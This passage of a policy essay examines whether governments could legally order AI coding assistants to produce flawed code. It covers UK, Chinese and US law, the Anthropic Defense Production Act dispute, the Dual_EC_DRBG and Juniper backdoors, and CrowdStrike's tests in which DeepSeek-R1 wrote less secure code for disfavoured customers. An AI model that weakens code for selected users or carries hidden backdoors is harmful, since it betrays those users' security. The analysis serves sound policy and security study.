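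Scholars disagree about how much Article 7 adds. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security policy, argued when the law appeared that it shifted companies' duties from helping to catch foreign spies towards helping China's own spies. In a 2018 declaration commissioned by Huawei, lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun concluded that Chinese law gave officials no power to make equipment makers plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, was unconvinced. He argued that legal limits don't effectively bind the Chinese state, so a foreign buyer can infer little from the absence of a written power. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, reads Article 7 more narrowly than most foreign critics. But he also thinks its wording matters less than they suppose, because officials have other ways to press companies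 for help.

Clarke and Daum therefore disagree more about the text than about its practical importance. A buyer mainly needs to know whether a company could refuse an order. Apple has challenged both the British and American governments in court and won at least some rulings. No Chinese company is publicly known to have brought a similar case against an intelligence agency. Secrecy could hide some refusals, but if companies could refuse safely, at least one refusal would probably have become public in nearly a decade.

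Two other Chinese measures are less relevant to sabotage than foreign discussions sometimes suggest. Rules from 2021 require makers of software and network equipment to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The makers must also repair them promptly, so the rules give nobody the power to order a flaw. They may, however, give intelligence agencies time to use accidental flaws before the repair. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced how such reports can reach the Ministry of State Security. If they are right, the sceptics' argument from incentives is slightly stronger for China, because an agency with a steady supply of accidental flaws has less need to risk ordering new ones.

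The 2023 measures on generative AI, which contain the rule about socialist values, apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give officials technical help, so an inspector could learn a good deal about a model. But the measures don't empower officials to order worse service for foreign users. China's Cybersecurity Law also forbids suppliers from installing malicious programs in their products, though on Clarke's view that wouldn't restrain an intelligence agency.

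### The American cases against Apple

The nearest American precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software for an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. The software would let investigators guess the passcode quickly without the phone erasing itself. Apple could tie the software to that phone's identification number so that it would run on no other device.

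A court was thus willing to make a company build a less secure version of its product for a single device. But the attacker's employer owned the phone and had agreed to the search, and the order was public. Apple objected that the All Writs Act did not give the court this power and that making it write code was compelled speech. The government withdrew in March after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court ruled on the matter.

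A magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request that February. He concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that the All Writs Act only fills gaps in court procedure. A law that explicitly lets the president compel companies would put the government in a stronger position.

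### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is such a law. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it against Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted contracts to allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree.

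The Act's main powers of compulsion are in Title I. The president can require a company to fill government orders for an existing product before other orders, and officials regularly use this power. He can also make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials and services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary for national defence. Rozenshtein writes that governments have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. The Biden administration had already used another part of the Act to make AI companies report on their training, so Anthropic would have struggled to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all.

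Rozenshtein's analysis depends on what the government demands. If it wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that the model and its weights would stay the same and that the Act lets the president set the conditions. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service, so an unrestricted Claude would be a product it doesn't sell. Federal rules normally let a company turn down a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government here.

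Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude and remove its safeguards would be harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws, and it recently applied this "major questions doctrine" to strike down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs.

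An order to retrain a model might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision, the government would be making Anthropic express values it rejects. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression. But several justices doubted how far that principle goes, and some scholars deny that companies speak through their models.

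By Rozenshtein's reasoning, an order to train a backdoor into a model would have a weak legal basis, because it too would demand a new product. An order to add a sentence to the system prompt is harder to classify, because it needs no retraining and officials might describe it as a condition on how the company supplies an existing service. But the Act is for getting the government things it needs, and the flawed code would go to a foreign customer who had asked for something else. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I also requires a finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. It is hard to imagine officials making that finding about a broken login page. However, a free-speech defence might be weaker than in Anthropic's dispute, because a missing security check expresses less than a refusal to help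 with autonomous weapons.

Rozenshtein expects a company that receives a formal order to comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. The Act imposes no general duty of silence on recipients, but the government could classify the contract. He also argues that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic did not give in, and the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*).

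The Defense Production Act remains in force under a short-term extension. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that Congress had moved its expiry date to 30 September 2026. A stopgap budget signed in early September then extended the Act for as long as the stopgap lasts, until 11 December at the latest, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. The administration turned to the Act in October to raise petrol and diesel production, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports. The president can currently invoke Title I whenever he thinks national defence requires it. A House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 but limit Title I orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

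### Cutting off foreigners and excluding a provider

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a second article by Rozenshtein, who describes this as the first enforcement of export controls against a live AI model. Officials said a trusted partner had got round the model's safeguards in a way that enabled a cyber weapon. Anthropic called it a narrow vulnerability that regulators already knew about and that competing models shared. Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

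The order withdrew a service rather than degrading its code, but its outcome is relevant to selective sabotage. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so it had to shut the models off for practically everyone. A secret order to give bad code to all foreigners would run into the same problem, but an order that named a particular company's account would not.

After the talks failed, Hegseth had already punished Anthropic in another way, by designating it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Congress wrote both with sabotage in mind. One is the 2018 law that DHS later used against DeepSeek. Endrias and Rozenshtein explain that the other defines the risk as the possibility that an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert a system. They argue that a restriction stated in a contract is none of these things. Anthropic made a similar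 argument in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which describes the 2018 law as "designed to thwart intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors".

Two courts reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the older law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She called the record meant to justify the government's actions "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Thayer objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

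On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that Claude was a national-security risk. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

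Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over how the 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May. At the same hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her description would fit any large model, including those the Pentagon still buys. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

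The US government did not order flawed code in any of these actions. But the designation shows that refusing the government can be expensive, even when the government has no clear power to compel a company. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. A company quietly asked to commit sabotage would know this, but it would also know that a judge had overturned part of the punishment and that officials would have trouble defending a reprisal if they couldn't admit the real reason for it.

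### Changing a service for one customer

Courts have approved changes aimed at individual users of encrypted email. In 2007 *Wired* reported that Hushmail, a Canadian company, had given investigators 12 CDs of messages from three accounts. American prosecutors had obtained a Canadian court order through a treaty between the two countries. One version of Hushmail encrypted messages on the customer's computer, using a small program that the company's server sent each time. The company's chief technology officer told *Wired* that this gave little extra protection once someone targeted an individual account, since the server could send that customer an altered program. *Wired* did not establish how Hushmail had obtained the messages, so the case shows only that a targeted change was possible.

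In November 2020, a regional court in Cologne, Germany, ordered the email company Tutanota to build a function that would let police monitor one mailbox, which someone had used for extortion. Tutanota normally encrypted every incoming message for storage, and it continued to do so for other users. The company told *TechCrunch* that it was building the function while it appealed, and that police would see only new messages that arrived unencrypted.

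A German court was willing to make a company write new code that lowered security for only one customer, a suspect whose mail was to be read. An order to make a coding assistant produce flawed code would reach further, because that code would become part of software used by people whom no judge had considered. Any proportionality test ought to count this heavily against the order.

### What the law settles and what secrecy hides

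| Power | Reaches AI providers | Can require a product change | Can require weaker security | Can forbid disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK capability notice | Probably, if the model is hosted | Yes | Yes for access to data, unclear for generated code | Yes |
| UK national security notice | Probably, for operators in the UK | Yes | Not ruled out by the text | Yes |
| Australian notices | Yes | Yes | Only if selective and harmless to others | Yes |
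| Chinese National Intelligence Law | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| US All Writs Act | Yes, through a court | Disputed | One judge ordered it, another refused | Yes, if a court seals the case |
| US Defense Production Act | Probably | Disputed, especially for retraining | Untested | Only by classifying the contract |

None of these laws clearly authorises an order for flawed code, and only Australia's clearly forbids some such orders. The wording of the laws is therefore a weaker reason to exclude one country's providers than advocates of exclusion tend to assume. Britain's national security notice is at least as open-ended on paper as China's Article 7. The countries differ more in what happens after an order. A British minister needs a judge's approval, and American companies have publicly defied their government and won some of their cases. These differences help buyers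 only if the company objects to the order.

These safeguards also protect foreigners less than citizens. The retreat announced in Apple's case followed American pressure and covered Americans' data, but not the data of an Apple customer in Brazil. A foreign ministry choosing between British, American and Chinese assistants can't assume that safeguards meant for British or American residents would protect it.

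The absence of a known case is weak evidence that no government has tried. The public learned about Apple's notice from a leak, and about other orders because companies fought them. If a company complied quietly, the public would have neither source, and British, Australian and Chinese law all punish or restrain anyone who would reveal it. Published counts of notices would help a little, because they could show that a company had received three, but not whether any of them concerned generated code.

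A court could settle part of the question by ruling whether help with hacking includes writing flawed software for the target. The British tribunal may at least clarify the secrecy rules, since the rights groups Privacy International and Liberty are challenging the notices alongside Apple. Legislators could do more by forbidding orders to put any vulnerability, including a selective one, in a product, and by letting companies disclose an order after a fixed period. Outside auditors might catch violations if the law exempted them from the company's duty of silence. Even a perfect statute would not cover cases in which a government needs no order, as when American and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG.

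## Dual_EC_DRBG and other security products weakened by states

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries for their diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company through intermediaries in Liechtenstein. American codebreakers then helped design machines whose messages they could read. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. Greg Miller of the *Washington Post*, working with German and Swiss broadcasters, reported the operation in February 2020 from a classified CIA history.

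Very few employees knew who owned the firm. The chief executive, who did, fired an engineer in 1977 after the Americans complained that they could no longer read Syria's messages. The engineer had apparently repaired the machines on trips to Damascus. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen as a spy and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing of the arrangement. Several governments then suspended their contracts, but according to the CIA history, Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

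A spy agency that buys a manufacturer gains control of only that company's products. In the 2000s, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications and protects the government's own, got a formula called Dual_EC_DRBG into public standards that many companies followed. The evidence that it did so to spy is strong but circumstantial.

### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

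Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, a very long number that nobody else should be able to guess. A computer gathers a little real unpredictability from physical events, and a pseudorandom number generator stretches it into as many random-looking numbers as the computer's programs need. The generator holds a secret number, its state, and at every step it computes some output and a new state by fixed rules. Anyone who learns the state can therefore compute everything the generator will produce from then on.

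Programs send some of this output over the network openly. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a fresh random value that any eavesdropper can see, then uses more output from the same generator to make the connection's secret key. If the generator is sound, the public value reveals nothing about the key. But an eavesdropper who can work back from the public value to the generator's state can compute the key and read the customer's password, however good the cipher is. The eavesdropper can also record the traffic now and decrypt it years later, as *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) points out. With one common kind of digital signature, the same weakness reveals the server's identity key, which lets the eavesdropper impersonate the bank.

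### Two points and the number that links them

Dual_EC_DRBG stands for Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator. Here, an elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where x and y are whole numbers and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at twelve. A rule for adding points combines any two into a third. Adding a point Q to itself s times gives another point, written sQ, which a computer can find almost instantly even when s has 78 digits. Nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out s from Q and sQ. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on this difficulty.

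The standard gives two points, P and Q, which everyone can see. The generator's state is a secret number s. Writing x(A) for the x-coordinate of a point A, each step does two things:

output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(sP)

Now suppose that P = dQ for some number d, and that someone knows d. This person sees one block of output, 30 bytes long, and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them are the x-coordinate of a point on the curve, and one of those points is sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

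d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

and the x-coordinate of sP is the next state. The attacker never needs to find s. If d were 5, for instance, the attacker would only have to multiply the point behind the output by 5. In reality d is itself an enormous number.

A little more output shows which candidate is right. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, tested this with their own Q, for which they knew the linking number. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

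### What outsiders could and could not prove

A number d exists for any choice of P and Q, because the standard curves have a prime number of points, and on such a curve every point is a multiple of every nonzero point. Shumow and Ferguson could therefore prove that there was a number that would let its holder predict the generator's output, but not that anyone had it, since that depends on how the designer chose the points.

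A designer who picked a secret number d and multiplied one point by it to get the other would know d, while one who ran a published phrase through a hash function and used the result as Q's x-coordinate would know no more about d than anyone else. The points look alike either way, and an outsider who tried to compute d to find out which method was used would have to solve the problem whose difficulty makes elliptic curves useful for encryption.

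Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, notes that a designer can choose the points in Dual_EC_DRBG in a way that proves they know no backdoor. The standard included a mechanism for this, but apparently nobody ever used it. Since an innocent designer could easily have ended the suspicion this way, leaving the point Q unexplained was some evidence against the NSA.

### From draft to standard

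John Kelsey is a cryptographer at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency whose encryption standards much of the world follows. He says that the NSA supplied Dual_EC_DRBG and that NIST relied on the NSA's expertise in elliptic curves because it lacked its own. None of the workshop papers from the time named a designer.

Dual_EC_DRBG also entered an international standard. By 2003, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a draft on random numbers that did not include it, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved the draft. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the United States objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2005, ISO published a standard that included the generator.

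In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that July, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public half of a key pair whose private half was some random number. An attacker would need that number. Johnson added that Q could also be generated more openly, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and had told him not to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not seen at the time why this mattered.

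By January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the Canadian company Certicom, had worked out the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, and Certicom applied for a patent both on using it and on preventing it. The US patent office referred the application to the Defense Department. Bernstein and colleagues conclude from this that the NSA knew of the backdoor by April 2005 at the latest. The application became public in July 2006 and fully explained the weakness, but hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013.

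When people on the American drafting committee raised the problem, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised them not to. Its certification rules accepted only the original points, so a company that wanted to sell certified products to the government couldn't use the safer option of generating its own.

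Academic cryptographers raised a different objection, that the output was measurably biased. Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway showed this in 2006, followed by Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands. The obvious fix, dropping many more than 16 bits from each block, would also have closed the backdoor, because an attacker would have had too many possibilities to try. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without fixing the bias.

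A March 2007 revision made Dual_EC_DRBG easier to exploit. The 2006 version let programs mix extra data into the generator's state, which often stopped the attack by accident. The revision added another state update before the mixing, which made the attack work again. NIST said it added the update to protect earlier output if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have given this protection without restoring the backdoor. But committees also choose clumsy fixes for innocent reasons, so the revision is weaker evidence of intent than Johnson's email.

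Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, presented their attack in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They stated in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of intentionally putting in a backdoor. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, was blunter and wrote that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and it kept the generator in the standard. Nobody had such evidence, but NIST should not have waited for it, because a competent owner of the secret numbers would never have produced any.

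### The Snowden documents and RSA's contract

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, *ProPublica* and the *Guardian* reported on files from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers found in an international standard in 2007. In the memos the agency called its work on the standard "a challenge in finesse". The article didn't name Dual_EC_DRBG, but the description fits no other standard.

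NIST's list showed Dual_EC_DRBG in dozens of commercial software libraries, although most cryptographers had assumed that nobody used it, since it was thousands of times slower than its rivals. It was the default in BSAFE, a library from the American security company RSA, so programmers who didn't choose a generator got this one. Large technology companies licensed RSA's tools and built them into products for hundreds of millions of people.

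That December, Menn (2013) reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the generator BSAFE's default, citing two sources familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Most of the dozen current and former employees Menn interviewed thought RSA had been wrong to agree, but several said officials had presented the formula as an advance in security and concealed that they could break it. A longer version of the story in the Lincoln Daily News adds that business managers handled the deal and that most of the company's research group had left by then. After the deal, the NSA cited the generator's early use inside the government when it argued for NIST's approval.

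On 22 December, RSA (2013) denied having a "secret contract" to build in a "known flawed" generator and said it had never made any contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products". It didn't deny taking the money. Menn's report and RSA's denial can both be true if RSA didn't know about the flaw when it signed, as several of Menn's sources suggested.

RSA's defence is weaker for the years after the 2007 warning. The company said it had continued "to rely upon NIST as the arbiter", but NIST had relied on the NSA. In February 2014, RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, gave a commercial reason for the default. He said RSA increasingly sold encryption to the federal government and its suppliers, and the default helped its toolkits "meet government certification requirements" (Infosecurity Magazine, *RSA 2014*, 2014). According to Princeton's CITP, RSA stopped shipping the generator as the default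 only after NIST advised against it in September 2013.

The same weak formula was much easier to exploit in some products than in others, and BSAFE was among the easiest targets. In experiments from 2014 that Bernstein and colleagues summarise, researchers replaced the standard points in four software libraries with points whose linking number they knew, then attacked encrypted web connections. The attack took less than three seconds against one version of BSAFE on a cluster of 16 processors, about an hour against another version, and between one and three hours against Microsoft's library. The open-source library OpenSSL had a bug that made the generator fail its self-test, so probably nobody had ever used it there, even though a laboratory had certified it.

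### How strong the evidence of intent is

Nobody outside the NSA has published d or shown that the agency used it. Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, said in May 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected others to avoid it because it was ugly and slow, and was happy for them to choose their own parameters. But the certification rules kept vendors from choosing their own, and if the NSA expected nobody else to adopt the generator, it had no obvious reason to pay RSA to make it the default.

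A 2008 proposal co-written by an NSA employee also fits the attacker's needs. It would have extended the web's encryption protocol so that computers revealed more random data at the start of each connection, cutting the work of a typical attack by a factor of about 65,000. The Defense Department paid for the proposal. Its stated justification was "cryptographic parity", which Bernstein and colleagues could not make sense of.

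Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former director of research, wrote in early 2015 that the agency's failure to drop the generator after the 2007 warning was "regrettable". Baez, Bartlett and colleagues (2015) replied in an open letter from mathematicians and cryptographers that he "never issues a direct denial". The suppressed alternative for Q, the reported payment and the memos are hard to explain unless the backdoor was deliberate. But assembling that case took leaked files and court-style document requests, because the mathematics alone could show only that a backdoor was possible, as Shumow and Ferguson had found.

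### NIST withdraws the generator

Within weeks of the newspaper reports, NIST (2013) advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and admitted that the standard had never described where the generator's elliptic curve points came from. NIST (2014) removed the generator from the draft standard the following April, citing both its own evaluation and the public's lack of confidence. NIST published the final version, without the generator, in 2015.

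Kelsey's review of what went wrong is unusually frank for an official one. Besides NIST's dependence on the NSA, it cites an insular committee that played down outside criticism, a committee member who championed the generator, and records too poor to reconstruct events easily. NIST promised to name NSA employees as authors of any document they helped write, and to publish a response to every public comment. Kelsey thought these changes were "mostly" not enough against a well-funded attacker, and put more hope in hiring cryptographers who could judge a proposal for themselves.

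*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, reached a similar conclusion. The committee wrote that NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but must be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted". NIST couldn't simply stop asking, because a 2002 law directs it to consult agencies such as the NSA.

*Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) describes how the affair strengthened the wish of some governments and companies to write their own encryption standards, yet NIST remained the world's main source of them. This is awkward for the argument that fear of exposure restrains governments, because NIST, whose name was on the standard, recovered, and the NSA lost one method among many. American technology companies, most of which had no part in the scheme, complained that they were losing foreign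 customers after the Snowden disclosures.

### Someone changes Juniper's constant

Juniper Networks, an American company, sold NetScreen firewalls that also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links between offices or between an office and its staff. On 17 December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) explained what the intruders' code did. One change let an attacker log in to the firewall remotely as an administrator, and the other let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic without access to the firewall.

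*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a shorter account of the same research, traces the decryption flaw to October 2008, when Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS with its own Q instead of the standard one. Juniper later told customers that a second, sound generator processed the output before anything used it, which would have blocked the attack. But two parts of the program shared a loop counter, so the second generator never ran. An attacker also needs about 26 bytes of a random value that the firewall sends unencrypted. Most such devices send 20 bytes, as ScreenOS did until the 2008 release increased the length to 32.

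Each of these changes could be ordinary bad engineering, but together they allowed anyone who knew the number linking P to Juniper's Q to read VPN traffic from 2008 onward. Juniper has never explained how it generated that Q, so nobody outside the company can tell whether anyone knew the number.

In 2012 an intruder changed the point Q by replacing a few constants in Juniper's source code, including the expected answer to a built-in test. Juniper then distributed the altered code to customers in official updates. Whoever had chosen the new point could now decrypt the traffic, and anyone who had held the key to the old one lost access. Juniper was shipping the intruder's point in October 2013, when it assured customers that it used its own.

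No test of the firewall's behaviour would have revealed that Q had been replaced, because the numbers looked equally random before and after. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS also missed that the sound random number generator never ran. To confirm that the attack worked, the researchers bought a firewall, installed their own Q and decrypted VPN sessions, each from a recording of that session alone. Juniper's first repair only restored its old Q. The company promised to remove Dual_EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

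NSA staff call a weakness that only they can exploit NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Dual_EC_DRBG looked like a good example, since it is as strong as its elliptic curve against anyone who doesn't know d, the secret number relating its constants P and Q. The Juniper intruder didn't need the original d because they replaced Q with a value of their own. This change was far less conspicuous than adding a backdoor to a product that had none.

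Juniper told a congressional hearing little about the incident. In June 2020, Senator Ron Wyden and other members of Congress wrote to ask the company why it had adopted Dual_EC_DRBG and who had changed it. Reuters reported that October that Juniper had blamed an unnamed national government for the change. Wyden's office said the NSA had once told his staff about a "lessons learned" report on the incident, but that the agency now said it couldn't find the report.

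In September 2021, Jordan Robertson of Bloomberg reported that the Defense Department had made Dual_EC_DRBG a condition of some contracts with Juniper, and that a hacking group linked to the Chinese government had changed the constant in 2012. His account relies largely on unnamed sources. If they are right, a weakness that the US government pressed on Juniper helped the Chinese government for more than three years against customers that included US federal agencies.

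### None of these was a legal order

| | Crypto AG | Dual_EC_DRBG | Juniper's altered Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the weakness got in | Secret ownership | Standard-setting and a reported payment | Intrusion |
| Who could exploit it | The owners' codebreakers and anyone who worked out the design | Whoever knew d | Whoever chose the new Q |
| Who had to know | A few managers and designers | The NSA staff who chose the points | The intruders |
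| Time until strong public evidence | About 50 years | About 7 years | More than 3 years |
| What exposed it | A leaked CIA history | Snowden's documents | The company's own code review |

No court, minister or agency is known to have legally compelled a company to weaken a product in any of these cases. RSA could have turned down the contract. NIST was required to consult the NSA but not to obey it. If Robertson is right about the Pentagon, Juniper could also have refused and lost some sales. A ministry that asked only whether a supplier's government could lawfully order sabotage would have been falsely reassured, because these products were apparently weakened without such an order, and it would have learned nothing about the risk from intruders.

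The cases show that governments have been willing to weaken security products sold to foreigners, including those made by their own companies. This is evidence against the sceptics' claim that the commercial risk deters governments. The cases also count against choosing suppliers by whether their government is friendly, since Crypto AG was in neutral Switzerland and, according to the CIA history, its customers included allies of the United States.

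However, the record comes mostly from two leaks of American documents. No leak of similar size has come from Chinese or Russian intelligence, so the shortage of known Chinese cases is weak evidence that China doesn't do the same. The table is therefore not a reliable ranking of countries.

### How far the comparison with coding assistants holds

A government that ordered the check left out of the contractor's login page couldn't keep thieves from exploiting the flaw too, whereas only the holder of d could exploit the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. Intelligence services seem to value such exclusive access, since the NSA has a word for it, and most flaws in ordinary code don't offer it. A government could limit the danger by sabotaging only software that its own offices never run, but it would still have less reason to sabotage a login page than the NSA had to promote its generator.

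The flaw is also easier to recognise than the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. An expert who reads the right file can see that the program fails to check who clicked a link, whereas experts could read every line of the Dual_EC_DRBG standard and still not learn whether anyone held the secret key. (A backdoor in the model that wrote the code can be harder to find, since cryptographers have proved that some of those can escape any practical test.) But people all over the world could study the standard, including the points P and Q, while perhaps only one person will review the contractor's file.

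Everyone who used Dual_EC_DRBG as given in the standard had the same two elliptic-curve points, so Shumow and Ferguson needed to examine the design only once, and their findings applied to every product that used it. An AI coding assistant can write different code for each customer, so a secure login page written for one customer is very little evidence that the page it writes for another is secure.

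The staff of NIST and RSA could standardise and adopt Dual_EC_DRBG in good faith, because its backdoor depended on a secret number that the NSA never had to share. By contrast, an order to weaken a coding assistant for one customer would be hard to carry out without telling somebody at the provider. Crypto AG had a similar problem, and had to fire an engineer who fixed weaknesses he wasn't supposed to notice. A closer parallel to Dual_EC_DRBG would be a state agency that offers a provider something useful, perhaps a set of examples of supposedly secure code, with a weakness that the provider's engineers don't recognise and could honestly deny knowing about.

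A provider could easily deny sabotaging its coding assistant. People became suspicious of Dual_EC_DRBG within a year or two of its publication because it was slow, biased and supplied by a spy agency. One more missing check in generated code would not attract that kind of attention, and the provider could correct it the same day, whereas RSA and NIST had to explain a choice that had been in print for seven years.

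The researchers settled the technical questions about Juniper by comparing dozens of versions of ScreenOS going back nearly a decade. They found the releases in which the random numbers and then the constant had changed. But once a provider has replaced a hosted model, customers can compare only the code they kept. Anyone who hopes to catch a hosted assistant favouring some users over others has to test it while that version is still running.

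## What tests of deployed coding assistants have found

Two American companies have run large paired-prompt tests that changed only the description of the customer. Both found Chinese models that wrote less secure code for some customers than for others, but neither could show that anyone had intended the difference.

### Weaker code for groups that Beijing disfavours

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released that January. The researchers ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the answers.

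The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. With each task, they gave the model a one-line system prompt with one of 121 endings. One ending described the customer as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Others described an American company or a healthcare provider, or mentioned no customer. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the researchers ran each combination of task and prompt five times, collecting 30,250 answers per model.

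Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 of the answers by the same rules, and the grading model was right 91% of the time about whether code was vulnerable. Random grading errors would make a real difference between customers harder to detect rather than create a false one. Bias is a more serious worry because the grader might have judged a program more harshly if its text mentioned Tibet, and 85 answers are too few to rule that out across 121 descriptions.

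DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt described no customer. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system (software that runs machinery such as pumps) in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but these figures give an increase of 43%.

That comparison changes both the kind of software and the place. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes an earlier *Washington Post* report on the same research. The report gave 22.8% for industrial control systems, apparently with no group named. On those figures, nearly half of the increase came from the industrial setting, and naming Tibet added the remaining 4.4 percentage points. With 250 answers per description, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

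The *Post* also reported a much larger effect when the control system was for the Islamic State. In that case 42.1% of the answers were unsafe, and DeepSeek refused 61% of requests on the group's behalf. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* adds that the most secure code in the test went to projects for American clients. This pattern looks more like the result of a model learning which groups are bad than like sabotage by Chinese intelligence, which presumably cares more about American companies than about the Islamic State.

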